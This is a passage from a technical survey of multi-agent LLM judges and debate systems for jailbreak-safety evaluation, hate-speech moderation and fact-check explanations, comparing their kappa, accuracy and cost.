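The debate ends early if it immediately produces a plain verdict of safe or unsafe, if the critic and the defender state the same level of risk, or if a new turn largely repeats an earlier one. The system detects repetition with the Ratcliff-Obershelp measure, which finds the longest passage that two texts share, searches for further shared passages on either side of it, and divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length of the texts. The limit is 0.85, so two turns of 1,000 characters each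 would need to have 850 characters in common.

The rule about equal risk levels means a debater may concede, as one of ExplainHM's did over the cotton candy meme. The Multi-Agent Judge stops the debate when the debaters agree in this way. Stopping early is efficient when the case is clear, but if the defender concedes to a bad argument, the judge will not receive a better answer.

After the debate, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, with an explanation. Unlike the judge in CourtEval, it gives no score beforehand. A reply that is irrelevant or contains almost nothing suspicious gets 1 or 2, and one that reveals a little sensitive material of no direct use gets 3 or 4. Uncertain cases get 5 or 6. A reply that is clearly unsafe but lacks full practical detail gets 7 or 8, and one that gives direct, detailed help gets 9 or 10.

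### HAJailBench and its labels

HAJailBench contains 11,100 replies to requests that pursue 100 harmful goals, so it covers a limited number of subjects despite its size. The replies come from a range of chatbots and were obtained with various kinds of jailbreak. A judge that does well on one kind of jailbreak may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of safety judges based on 6,642 human-verified labels, reports that chatbots write in different styles, that jailbreaks distort their replies further, and that the usual ways of validating a judge ignore these differences.

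The researchers annotated the replies themselves. They used the judge's ten-point scale to score how much each reply would help someone do harm, regardless of what they thought of the request or the quality of the writing. One person scored each reply first, followed by GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. If the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the reply without seeing the models' scores.

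The researchers combined the human scores by first sorting them into three bands: safe (1 to 4), suspicious (5 and 6) and unsafe (7 to 10). They then averaged the scores in the band that most annotators had chosen, so scores of 8, 7 and 3 would become 7.5. If the annotators had chosen three different bands, the reply received a 5 or a 6.

People assigned every final score, but the models influenced which replies got a second review. If the first annotator made a mistake and both models made the same one, nobody checked it. GPT-4o is also one of the judges the researchers later tested against these labels. Any uncorrected mistake it shared with the annotator counts in its favour, so its result may be slightly too good.

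### Cohen's kappa

The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when one label is much more common than the other. In this invented example, a person and a model have each judged the same 100 replies.

| | Model: harmful | Model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: harmful | 14 | 6 | 20 |
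| Person: harmless | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 14 + 74 = 88 replies, so the observed agreement, p₀, is 0.88. Each of them calls 20% of the replies harmful. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the replies and "harmless" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieve:

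κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A model that called every reply harmless would agree with the person on 80 of the 100 replies, but its kappa would be zero.

Agreement and kappa can differ widely in practice. In *MultiBreak* (2026), human annotators and Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, agreed on 77% of one chatbot's replies, but kappa was only 0.145. For another chatbot, agreement was 93% and kappa was 0.827. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares Llama Guard with another automatic judge. The two agreed on 361 of 400 replies (about 90%), which gives a kappa of roughly 0.59. Much of the agreement was on harmless replies. Of the 62 replies that Llama Guard called unsafe, the other judge called 26 safe.

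Kappa does not show which way a judge errs. In the invented table, the model missed six harmful replies and wrongly flagged six harmless ones. A developer testing a chatbot before release would probably worry more about the six missed replies.

### Results on HAJailBench

With Qwen3-14B in all the roles, the Multi-Agent Judge reached a kappa of 0.7331, slightly below the 0.7589 that GPT-4o, a larger model, reached judging alone. Using public prices from July and August 2025, the researchers estimated that the debate cost 46% as much per reply as GPT-4o.

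At about $0.0004 per reply, judging all of HAJailBench by debate costs less than $5, while GPT-4o would have cost about $10. The saving would matter to a company that judges millions of replies a day, but hardly to a developer running a single test of this size.

GPT-4o is also an old baseline by now, and a stronger single judge makes fewer errors of some kinds but almost as many of others. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes a small test of two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as single judges. Among replies that a cheaper judge had found uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, wrongly flagged 58%. However, each of the newer models caught only one of the ten harmful replies that the cheaper judge had confidently passed.

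Models trained specifically as safety judges did badly on HAJailBench, where the best had a kappa of 0.3510. This may be due as much to the benchmark as to the models, since such models have their own definitions of harm, whereas the Multi-Agent Judge used the annotators' scale. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, reports a kappa of 0.80 for Llama Guard on a different set of replies, level with a multi-agent judge and close to the 0.84 between people. The multi-agent judge had a higher F1 (0.99 against 0.90), but Llama Guard ran 47 times faster and used an eighteenth of the tokens.

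### The number of rounds

The clearest evidence on debate comes from an experiment that used Qwen3-14B throughout and varied only the maximum number of debate rounds. With no rounds, the judge scored the reply after the usual preparation but without arguments from a critic or a defender.

| Rounds | Kappa | Estimated cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5709 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.6955 | $2.87 |
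| 2 | 0.7143 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.7331 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.7260 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.7221 | $4.66 |

Three rounds of debate raised kappa by 0.1622, a much clearer improvement than ExplainHM's debate brought on memes. The first round accounted for 0.1246 of this, or 77%, and the next two added 0.0188 each. In a single round each side speaks once, so at most one of them can answer the other. This suggests that most of the benefit comes simply from stating both cases, and less from the longer exchange, which is the main difference from the meme system.

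Kappa falls slightly after three rounds. The researchers think long debates between small models introduce noise and accumulate errors. That is plausible, but the fall is only 0.011 over two extra rounds, and with 11,100 replies each kappa has a standard error of a little under 0.01 from sampling alone. The error is possibly larger, because replies about the same goal tend to resemble each other. The researchers also chose three rounds as the best setting on the same benchmark they used for their main result, so 0.7331 may be slightly too high.

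Selecting the five aspects appears to matter much less than debating. Without this selection, the three-round system still reached 0.7239, a loss of about 0.009. The researchers nevertheless name aspect selection as one of the system's two most important parts. The preparation steps may help more when there is no debate. A judge with only the preparation had a kappa of 0.5709, compared with 0.5200 for a judge without debate, selected aspects, clean-up of irrelevant text or refusal screening.

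The improvement also held on another benchmark, the main test set from *JAILJUDGE*, where the Multi-Agent Judge had a kappa of 0.6843. JailJudge, the system Liu and colleagues designed, had a kappa of 0.6008 with the same underlying model and cost about 7% less.

### Would several separate verdicts do as well?

Judging 10,000 replies cost $1.24 without a debate and $4.13 with the three-round system. Part of the improvement could therefore come from spending three times as much on each reply. The researchers did not test taking the majority of three separate verdicts from the judge without a debate, which would have cost $3.72. Neither the single judges in their appendix, which each give one score in one pass, nor the comparisons with larger models show whether the extra spending explains part of the improvement.

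JailJudge provides some indirect evidence. Like the Multi-Agent Judge, it calls a model several times for each reply, and it cost slightly more on HAJailBench when both used Qwen3-14B. Its kappa was about 0.55, lower than that of the judge without a debate, so more calls evidently do not guarantee better verdicts. But JailJudge uses different instructions, and some of its agents see the others' conclusions before they vote, so it is a poor substitute for a test of independent verdicts.

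Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test with GPT-4. On their main test set, a single verdict with reasoning had an F1 of 80.9% for the harmful label, and combining several verdicts by a formula raised this to 83.2%. The full JailJudge system, which made additional calls to the model, reached 91.3%, so combining verdicts by formula achieved only a small part of the full system's gain.

A majority of three verdicts from Qwen3-14B would be more reliable than one if the model misses a harmful passage only some of the time, but not if it misses the same passage every time. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o mini's verdicts with human labels on 200 replies. The model made 14 errors, 13 of which were harmful replies judged safe. Asking such a judge again may repeat the error, whereas a critic prompted to look for harm may examine the reply more closely.

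A critic might do that just as well without a defender. The researchers did not include a consultancy condition, in which the judge reads only the critic's case, so the experiment shows that the discussion helps but not whether the opposition contributes. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that on reasoning problems, identical models that discussed their answers did no better than models that revised their own answers alone, though the models that held discussions had no assigned sides.

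### How JailJudge produces and rates its explanations

The designers of the Multi-Agent Judge measured how well its scores matched human ones but did not evaluate the accompanying explanations. Their results therefore cannot show whether a developer would learn anything from the explanations, or whether the explanations even fit the scores. Liu and colleagues had already found such mismatches in 2024. When GPT-4 judged replies to elaborate role-play requests, it sometimes identified the danger correctly but concluded that no jailbreak had occurred.

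They designed JailJudge partly to prevent this. It uses seven agents, all played by GPT-4 in the original version, and none has to defend an assigned position. Three judging agents each read the request and the reply, write a reason and give a score from 1 to 10. JailJudge converts each score s into three weights:

- 0.9 × s/10 for "the jailbreak succeeded"
- 0.9 × (1 − s/10) for "the jailbreak failed"
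- 0.1 for "undecided"

Dempster's rule then combines the three sets of weights. It multiplies them together, discards every combination in which one agent supports success and another supports failure, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. "Undecided" is compatible with either side, so those combinations are kept unless they also contain a conflict. The new score is the combined weight for success multiplied by ten. If the agents gave 8, 8 and 3, the result would be about 8.1, well above their average of 6.3, because two agents that agree strengthen each other.

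The formula can combine only the scores, so JailJudge keeps the reason given by the agent whose score is closest to the combined score. In this example, that would be one of the two agents that gave an 8. Three voting agents then each accept or reject that reason and the combined score, and explain their decision. Another agent reads the votes and writes the final reason and score. Any score above 2 counts as a successful jailbreak.

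Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the final reasons from 1 to 5, considering whether the reason was sound, the score was reasonable and the two were consistent. They also asked three people whether the explanations for 200 items from each of four test sets were reasonable, and took the majority answer. On average, the majority accepted 95.29% of JailJudge's explanations.

The table compares GPT-4's ratings with the accuracy of the verdicts.

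| Test set | Accuracy of verdicts | GPT-4's rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| JAILJUDGE, main set | 94.4% | 4.52 |
| JBB Behaviors | 96.2% | 3.69 |
| JAILJUDGE, ten languages | 92.3% | 4.68 |
| WildTest | 91.1% | 4.70 |

The explanations received their highest rating on WildTest, where the verdicts were least accurate, and their lowest on JBB Behaviors, where the verdicts were most accurate. On WildTest, JailJudge detected only 59% of the harmful replies. The mix of items may partly explain this mismatch, since only about one in six WildTest replies is harmful and it is easy to write a good explanation of why a refusal is harmless. Still, a developer could not use these ratings to tell where the verdicts were reliable.

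GPT-4's instructions did not include the human label, so a well-argued reason for a wrong verdict could earn full marks. GPT-4 was also rating text it had written itself. Even so, JailJudge scored only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on the four sets than a single GPT-4 judge that gave its reasoning.

The human ratings avoid the problem of a model rating its own work, but people may also accept convincing reasons for wrong verdicts. The four accuracies average 93.5%, slightly less than the share of explanations that people accepted. Unless the sampled items were easier than the rest, the evaluators must have accepted some explanations of verdicts that did not match the labels. In some of those cases, the label may have been wrong.

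Neither rating measures faithfulness. The final agent writes its explanation after seeing a score, three votes, and a reason selected because the agent that wrote it gave a score close to the combined one. The explanation may accurately describe the harm in the reply but omit what determined the judgement, such as two judging agents outweighing a third.

The gap is wider in JailJudge Guard, a small model that Liu and colleagues trained on more than 35,000 examples with reasons and scores from the seven-agent system. It judges each reply in a single pass and was right on 91.9% of the main test set. GPT-4 rated its explanations at 4.49, almost as high as the original system's. The small model learned to write reasons like those that follow scoring and voting, but it holds no vote before giving its verdict.

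## Hate speech and social media posts: debates with more than two viewpoints

The creators of hate speech datasets disagree about what hate speech is. Suppose that annotators for one dataset are told to label any insult to a nationality as hateful, while annotators for another are told to look for a threat or a call to exclude people. A post claiming that people from a certain country can't drive would be labeled hateful in the first dataset and acceptable in the second, and both labels would be correct under their own rules. A model that has learned the first rule will lose accuracy on the second dataset even if it interprets every post correctly. A debate between an agent arguing "harmful" and one arguing "harmless" may not reveal why, because the agents can argue without mentioning that they use different definitions. Some designers therefore assign each agent a viewpoint and let it reach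 its own verdict.

### PREDICT: an agent for each definition

Park, Kim and colleagues built an early system of this kind, *PREDICT* (2024). Each of its agents uses the labelling criteria of one existing dataset to decide whether a post is hateful, and gives reasons. Agents that disagree then debate, and a judge labels the post and explains the label, taking both sides into account. For the post about drivers, the agent with the broad definition would argue that the post insults a nationality, and the agent with the narrow definition would reply that it threatens nobody.

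Park and colleagues tested PREDICT on five public datasets. Across them, it performed better than methods tied to one set of criteria and better than a majority vote. This is useful to a researcher who doesn't know which definition will apply, but a moderator usually has the platform's written policy to follow, and a compromise among five other definitions may not match it. Gajewska and colleagues also point out that the agents represent positions in an argument, not the sensitivities of particular users.

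A more recent system, described in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), was more accurate and fairer on a demographically diverse dataset than methods that prompt a model directly. With this comparison, the gain could come from the additional viewpoints, the additional calls to the model or the exchange between agents.

### How MV-Debate works

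Lu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *MV-Debate*, divide the work by ways of reading a post, not by definitions of harm. Their system handles posts that combine text with an image, and it has four debating agents:

- The surface analyst considers only the explicit words and visible details.
- The deep reasoner looks for implied meanings and hidden intentions.
- The modality contrast agent checks whether the image and the text support or contradict each other.
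- The social contextualist adds cultural and social background.

Each agent answers yes or no and gives a short reason. For the meme about golfing through the pandemic, which ExplainHM misread, the social contextualist would be the agent to recognise a joke about a president. No agent is assigned an answer to defend, so all four may agree, which ends the debate immediately.

If they disagree, a judge model scores each response for coherence, consistency and plausibility. A reflection agent then points out errors and suggests corrections, the two agents with the highest scores rewrite their responses, and the judge scores the new versions. The system calculates the average gain:

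Δ = ½ [(ŝ₁ − s₁) + (ŝ₂ − s₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the old scores, and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ are the new ones. The system accepts the reflection only if the average gain, Δ, is at least 0.1. Suppose the scores rise from 0.70 to 0.85 and from 0.62 to 0.71. The gains of 0.15 and 0.09 average 0.12, so the system accepts the reflection. If the second score had stayed at 0.62, the average would have been 0.075, and the system would have rejected the reflection even though one response had clearly improved.

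This gate can reject revisions only after the agents have made them, because the system needs the new scores to calculate Δ. Lu and colleagues nonetheless present it as a way to avoid unnecessary reflection. They report over 60% fewer reflection calls than if all four agents reflected, but restricting the rewriting to two agents would by itself halve the calls.

In the next round, every agent reads the response with the highest score and answers again. After three rounds, or earlier if the agents agree, a summary agent reads the accumulated record and gives the verdict. The judge doesn't know the right answer and scores responses on how plausible they seem, so a fluent misreading can get the highest score in the first round and become the starting point for all four agents in the second.

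### Results and ablations

Lu and colleagues tested how well the system detects sarcasm, hateful memes and misinformation, using 500 posts for each task. The table gives accuracy followed by F1, in per cent.

| System | Sarcasm | Hateful memes | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 78.5 / 75.4 | 75.2 / 71.5 | 73.4 / 75.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet alone | 82.5 / 84.9 | 72.2 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 73.9 |
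| MV-Debate, Claude 4 Sonnet in all four debating roles | 90.2 / 86.1 | 80.4 / 70.5 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
| MV-Debate, four different commercial models | 92.3 / 93.1 | 80.8 / 70.9 | 81.7 / 70.1 |

The debate with four different models was the most accurate system on every task, but its F1 on hateful memes was slightly below GPT-4o's. If F1 refers to the label "hateful", as is usual, accuracy and F1 together imply that the debate correctly flagged about 117 hateful memes and GPT-4o about 156. The debate was still more accurate overall because it wrongly flagged about 65 fewer harmless memes. GPT-4o alone would therefore suit a platform that cares more about catching abuse than about keeping harmless memes up.

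Using a larger model in the debating roles raised accuracy on both sarcasm and hateful memes, from 62% to 79% on the latter. The figures for the other ablations match only the results on sarcasm, which need not be harmful. With Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick in the four debating roles, accuracy was 82.1%. It fell to 75.7% without the modality contrast agent, 77.5% without the social contextualist, 78.4% without the deep reasoner and 80.4% without the surface analyst. A contradiction between picture and caption is a typical sign of sarcasm, so it is unsurprising that removing the modality contrast agent lowered accuracy the most, and the order might be different for hate speech. Lu and colleagues did not test replacing the missing agent with a copy of another, so the drops may be due to having three agents instead of four rather than to losing a particular viewpoint.

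With Llama 4 as the debater, the system scored almost seven points higher on sarcasm than Llama 4 alone, which scored 75.4%. Some of this improvement may have come from stronger models, since Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge and two OpenAI models supplied the reflections and the final verdict. Claude alone scored 82.5%, slightly more than the whole system.

The exchange between agents helped only when the judge filtered the responses. When the agents read all earlier responses instead of only the best one, accuracy with Llama 4 fell from 82.1% to 70.1%, five points below Llama 4 alone. With Claude in the debating roles, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 80.4%, also below the single model.

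Lu and colleagues say the transcripts support auditing and user trust, but they did not test either claim. They also did not compare the debate with a simple vote among the four agents.

### Why exchanging answers may add nothing

Choi and colleagues made that comparison on seven benchmarks, with five copies of a model exchanging answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single copy averaged 62.0%, a majority vote without discussion 72.4%, and the best of nine forms of debate 69.9%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 72.1%, 76.9% and 73.8%.

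Their mathematical model gives a reason. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After seeing everyone's answers, including its own, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

In an example where three agents must label a post, each starts with a weight of 3 on the correct label and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5. If c of the three answers are correct, every agent's probability of being right becomes (3 + c)/8.

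| Correct answers in the first round | Probability of this outcome | Each agent's new probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.750 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.500 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 0.6 again. The agents become more confident when the first answers happen to be right and less reliable when they happen to be wrong, and the two effects cancel. Such a process, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

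A majority vote on the agents' first answers does help. At least two of the three agents are correct in 64.8% of cases (21.6% + 43.2%). If the agents exchange answers before voting, the majority is correct slightly less often, in 64.2% of cases, because the exchange has made their errors more alike.

The proof assumes that agents learn from each other by counting answers, so a good argument and a bad one for the same label have the same effect. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, the average rises, and a debate can beat a vote. Choi and colleagues accept this, and they improved their own debates by giving correct responses more influence. The filter in MV-Debate may work similarly if the responses its judge favours are more often right. The theorem does not directly apply to designs like ExplainHM or the Multi-Agent Judge, in which a separate judge decides between opposing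 arguments.

Voting can also lower accuracy on cases that the agents all tend to get wrong. If three agents each independently have a 40% chance of being right, their majority vote has only a 35.2% chance.

HH-RLHF, the benchmark closest to harmfulness judgements, tests whether a model can predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Some debates scored higher than voting. The best reached 54.0% with Llama, compared with 49.7% for voting, and 50.7% with Qwen, compared with 48.7%. These results provide little evidence about debate on questions of harm, because guessing would be right half the time and the scores are consistent with a test of only 300 questions, for which the standard error is about three percentage points.

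### Adding confidence scores

One way to give correct answers more influence is to tell each agent how confident the others are. Mao, Hills and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs*, using posts about mental health and "sharenting", or sharing children's personal information online. For the sharenting task, the models had to identify risky behaviours in Facebook posts, such as revealing a child's age or medical condition.

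Two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B, first label each post separately. They debate only if their labels differ, which happened on 26% of posts on average. Each model then receives the other's reasoning on every label, with confidence scores from 1 to 10, and keeps or changes its own answer. If the labels still differ, either a third model or a random choice decides the final label.

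Confidence scores are useful only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When each response had a single score, a wrong decision on a risky behaviour scored lower than a right one only 51–59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When each label had its own score, this rose to 58–72%.

Even so, the debates added little accuracy. For the risky behaviours, Qwen alone had a macro-F1 of 80.8%, and a majority vote over five of its answers reached 81.4%. Combining the two models' first answers, with the third model settling disagreements, gave 81.1%. An ordinary debate gave 81.2%, and the best version with separate confidence scores gave 81.4%, the same as Qwen's majority vote. On life events mentioned in posts about mental health, ordinary debate (73.0%) did slightly worse than Qwen alone (73.7%), and the best version with separate scores did slightly better (74.8%).

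The text of the debates was more useful than the labels they produced. Mao and colleagues asked another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate how risky each post about a child was on a four-level scale. Its macro-F1 was 56.1% with only the post, 57.1% when it also saw the behaviours that experts had marked, and 66.0% with the debate transcripts. Mao and colleagues think the transcripts contain details that the labels leave out, such as whether a parent gave a child's exact age or only the school year.

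Llama reached 65.3% when given five sets of reasoning written by a single model. About nine of the ten points gained therefore required no debate, and the remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Detailed reasoning clearly helped Llama, but there is little sign that it mattered whether two models had discussed it.

### Debates compared with panels

If the benefit comes mainly from having several opinions, a panel of different models might provide it without any discussion. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested both arrangements on choosing the better of two answers to a question. They showed each pair in both orders. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first is inconsistent.

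The panels combined the votes of three different models. The debates used ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model take on roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. The table shows how often the verdicts were inconsistent for pairs of clearly different quality ("easy") and pairs of similar quality ("hard").

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model in the stronger panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
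| Stronger panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best single model in the weaker panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B in debate | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 30B in debate | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Panels helped slightly, but debates made results worse in three cases out of four. Feng and colleagues also tried debates with fewer rounds, a different set of roles, or simultaneous speaking, but each was still less consistent than a judge without a debate.

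The panels used different models while the debates used copies of a single model, so these results do not isolate the effect of discussion. When Lu and colleagues ran ChatEval with four different open models on their three tasks, it averaged 77.0% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the best of the four alone. The tasks and measures differ, but the contrast suggests ChatEval may need different models to work well.

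A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues show that, across thirteen models, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors. Consistency is therefore informative about models in general, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular debate reached the right verdict.

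Having a model write down its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair worked better on the hard pairs than either panel did, and took less computation. It reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that models otherwise change their standards from one comparison to the next. For content moderation, this would favour defining harm before the debate begins, as PREDICT does for each of its agents.

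### Reporting disagreement instead of resolving it

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue that a single answer, which votes, panels and most debates produce, is the wrong aim when people disagree about harm. Their system asks five agents whether to keep or remove a post. All five use the same model, but their instructions emphasise different concerns: harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. The system then checks whether the agents agree and whether their reasons are similar.

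If one agent reads the invented post about the new family and the bins as a complaint about rubbish and another reads it as a jibe at foreigners, they need more information about the family. But two agents could both read it as a mild jibe and still disagree because one gives more weight to free expression. More facts would not settle that disagreement, and in that case Wawer and Chudziak would send the post to a human moderator.

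They tested these categories on 600 posts from a hate speech dataset that keeps each annotator's answer. The last column shows how much the annotators disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Default action | Posts | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | Decide | 24 | 0.638 |
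| Different | Different | Seek more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Send to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

People disagreed more about the posts that the agents disagreed on, so the agents' verdicts contain information about how contested a post is. The evidence for distinguishing the two kinds of disagreement is much weaker. Human disagreement was 0.751 in one group and 0.782 in the other, and the test doesn't show that the first group lacked facts or that the second had a conflict of values. People also disagreed quite a lot (0.638) about the 24 posts that the system would decide without further explanation.

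The categories are an imprecise way to flag posts with high human disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak found 84.5% of these posts this way, but only 40.1% of the posts they flagged had high disagreement, compared with 33.3% for flagging at random. Flagging posts only by how different the agents' reasons were gave 34.7%.

The method also relies on the reasons that the agents state. If a model chooses "remove" first and writes its reasons afterwards, similar reasons do not show that two agents reached their verdicts in similar ways. Wawer and Chudziak treat the reasons as observable justifications, not as proofs, and acknowledge that similarity between texts is a crude measure of similarity in reasoning. A moderator can still use the output as a list of considerations, without assuming that they explain the verdict.

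### Different verdicts for different readers

PRISM, a system by Gajewska and colleagues, tailors its verdicts to each user. It learns from the user's feedback how sensitive they are to insults, violence, dehumanising language and other features. A manager agent selects up to three experts (a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist) and tells them about these sensitivities. If the experts disagree, another agent can answer as the user might, and a final agent decides whether to hide the post.

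The experiment used ratings from 100 annotators as stand-ins for users, and GPT-4.1 mini as the model. A single rule for everyone had a macro-F1 of 61.8% against each annotator's judgements. One model call that included the user's profile reached 74.5%, and the full system reached 81.5%. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from including the user's profile, and the rest from dividing the work among agents.

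These scores may be too high, because some of the ratings used for testing were probably also used to build the profiles. The annotators had rated at most 25 posts each, so the 1,702 test cases must include at least two thirds of all their ratings. In a separate experiment with held-out ratings, however, both personalised versions beat the single rule after only two pieces of feedback.

PRISM also hides too much. It caught 750 of the 752 posts that users considered hateful but hid 311 of the 950 that they considered acceptable. Gajewska and colleagues argue that this balance is justified because unwanted exposure usually hurts more than excessive filtering, but users may disagree if they lose a third of the acceptable posts in a heated discussion.

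### Why a platform must still decide

A personal filter protects only the person who uses it. If the family at number 12 hides the post about the bins, the neighbours can still read it and join in. The platform has to decide whether anyone may see a threat or a post that publishes someone's address, and protection for the person targeted should not depend on what other readers tolerate. When the platform removes a post, the user who wrote it also needs to know which rule it broke, and a report that five agents disagreed does not identify the rule.

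Both groups of researchers leave room for such decisions. Wawer and Chudziak let other rules override their categories. High-risk and legally sensitive posts go to a human even if all the agents agree, while the system decides low-risk cases itself if human review would cost too much. In their test, 458 of the 600 posts fell into the two categories that the system would not decide by default. They had chosen the posts to cover different levels of human disagreement, so the share in ordinary traffic might well be lower, but even a small share would be a lot of posts for a large platform to review.

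Gajewska and colleagues warn that personal control can shift the work of staying safe onto the people who receive the most abuse. They propose that the platform enforce a minimum standard for severe toxicity and use personal profiles only for posts whose harm depends heavily on context. Users who do not want to train a filter by reading abusive posts could subscribe to a profile maintained by a civil society organisation they trust.

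## Fact-checking: does debate make explanations faithful?

When a platform removes a user's post, the user needs to know the real reasons. But the designers of the moderation systems described so far mainly measured accuracy and, in some cases, how good the explanations seemed to readers. In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) aimed for faithfulness. They used a debate to correct a language model's explanations of why a claim is true, false or half-true.

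Kim and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the evidence supplied, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg require it to reflect how the system reached its verdict. An explanation can meet either definition without meeting the other, so a debate that removes factual errors may still not show why the system reached its verdict.

### Two reviewers and a list of errors

One claim in the data is that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of jokes about a country founded by geniuses and run by idiots. The evidence is an article whose writers found no credible sign that he did and reported that the list seems to come from a blogger named Fritz Edmunds. GPT-3.5 receives the claim, the evidence and the label "false", and writes a first explanation.

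Two agents then look for mistakes in it. Kim and colleagues call them debaters, but neither has a position to defend, so "reviewers" describes them better. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each reviewer lists the errors in the explanation, quotes the sentences that contain them and suggests corrections.
2. A judge decides whether the two lists agree. It does not decide whether the claim is true.
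3. If the lists differ, each reviewer reads the other's list, adds any valid points it had missed and removes its own mistakes. The judge then compares the lists again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. A refiner receives both final lists and rewrites the explanation.

The reviewers look for nine types of error. "Intrinsic" errors distort something in the evidence, and "extrinsic" errors add something that isn't there.

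| Type of error | How it might appear in an explanation of the Foxworthy claim |
|---|---|
| Entity, intrinsic | Forum users credited "Fritz Foxworthy" with the list |
| Entity, extrinsic | Forum users credited Elon Musk |
| Event, intrinsic | The checkers found no sign that anyone had credited Edmunds |
| Event, extrinsic | Foxworthy himself discovered that Edmunds wrote the jokes |
| Noun phrase, intrinsic | The forum users become "the original user" |
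| Noun phrase, extrinsic | The forum users become "a mysterious user" |
| Reasoning coherence | The facts given do not support the conclusion |
| Overgeneralisation | Edmunds started the rumour and put the blame on Foxworthy |
| Irrelevant evidence | Foxworthy is famous for his jokes about rednecks |

Kim and colleagues say that one reviewer uses this list and the other doesn't, so that each might catch what the other missed. But both reviewers' prompts in the appendix include the list.

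An example from Kim and colleagues shows how two reviewers can agree on an error that doesn't exist. The first explanation stated that the claim "suggests" Foxworthy wrote the list. One reviewer objected that he didn't write it, although the sentence only described the claim, which does name him as the writer. The other reviewer adopted the objection in the next round, the judge declared agreement, and the refiner changed the text to "falsely suggests". The edit did no damage. A single self-critical model had raised almost the same objection and made almost the same edit, although Kim and colleagues present the case as one where debate caught errors that the single model had missed.

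### What the debate improved

Kim and colleagues used PolitiHop, a dataset with 445 test claims about politics that each require several pieces of evidence. They compared the debate with three simpler methods: asking for an explanation directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning first, and having one model criticise and revise its own explanation. GPT-4 Turbo rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanations matched the evidence, both sentence by sentence and for the whole text, each with and without the list of error types. Four trained crowdworkers also checked explanations of 20 claims.

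| Method | GPT-4 Turbo's ratings (lowest to highest of the four) | Explanations without errors, out of 20 | Errors found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 4.70–4.92 | 4 | 25 |
| Reasoning first | 4.76–4.96 | 1 | 42 |
| Self-criticism | 4.70–4.89 | 4 | 32 |
| Debate | 4.82–4.99 | 6 | 17 |

The debate did best in the human check, but it produced only two more error-free explanations than a direct request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fourteen of its 20 explanations still contained an error. The drop in total errors, from 25 with a direct request to 17 with debate, is more encouraging. Self-criticism raised the total to 32, which Kim and colleagues attribute to imprecise feedback that led the model to make misguided changes. A second reviewer may therefore help. However, the study did not test two reviewers who never read each other's lists, so it is unclear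 whether the exchange between them contributed anything.

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings are of little use here. It gave nearly full marks to every method, including the one whose explanations people accepted only once in 20 cases. Kim and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well its ratings matched the human ones. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about zero when they are unrelated, and the four values ranged from 0.008 to 0.150. GPT-4 Turbo rated the debate highest only when it used the list of error types that had guided the reviewers.

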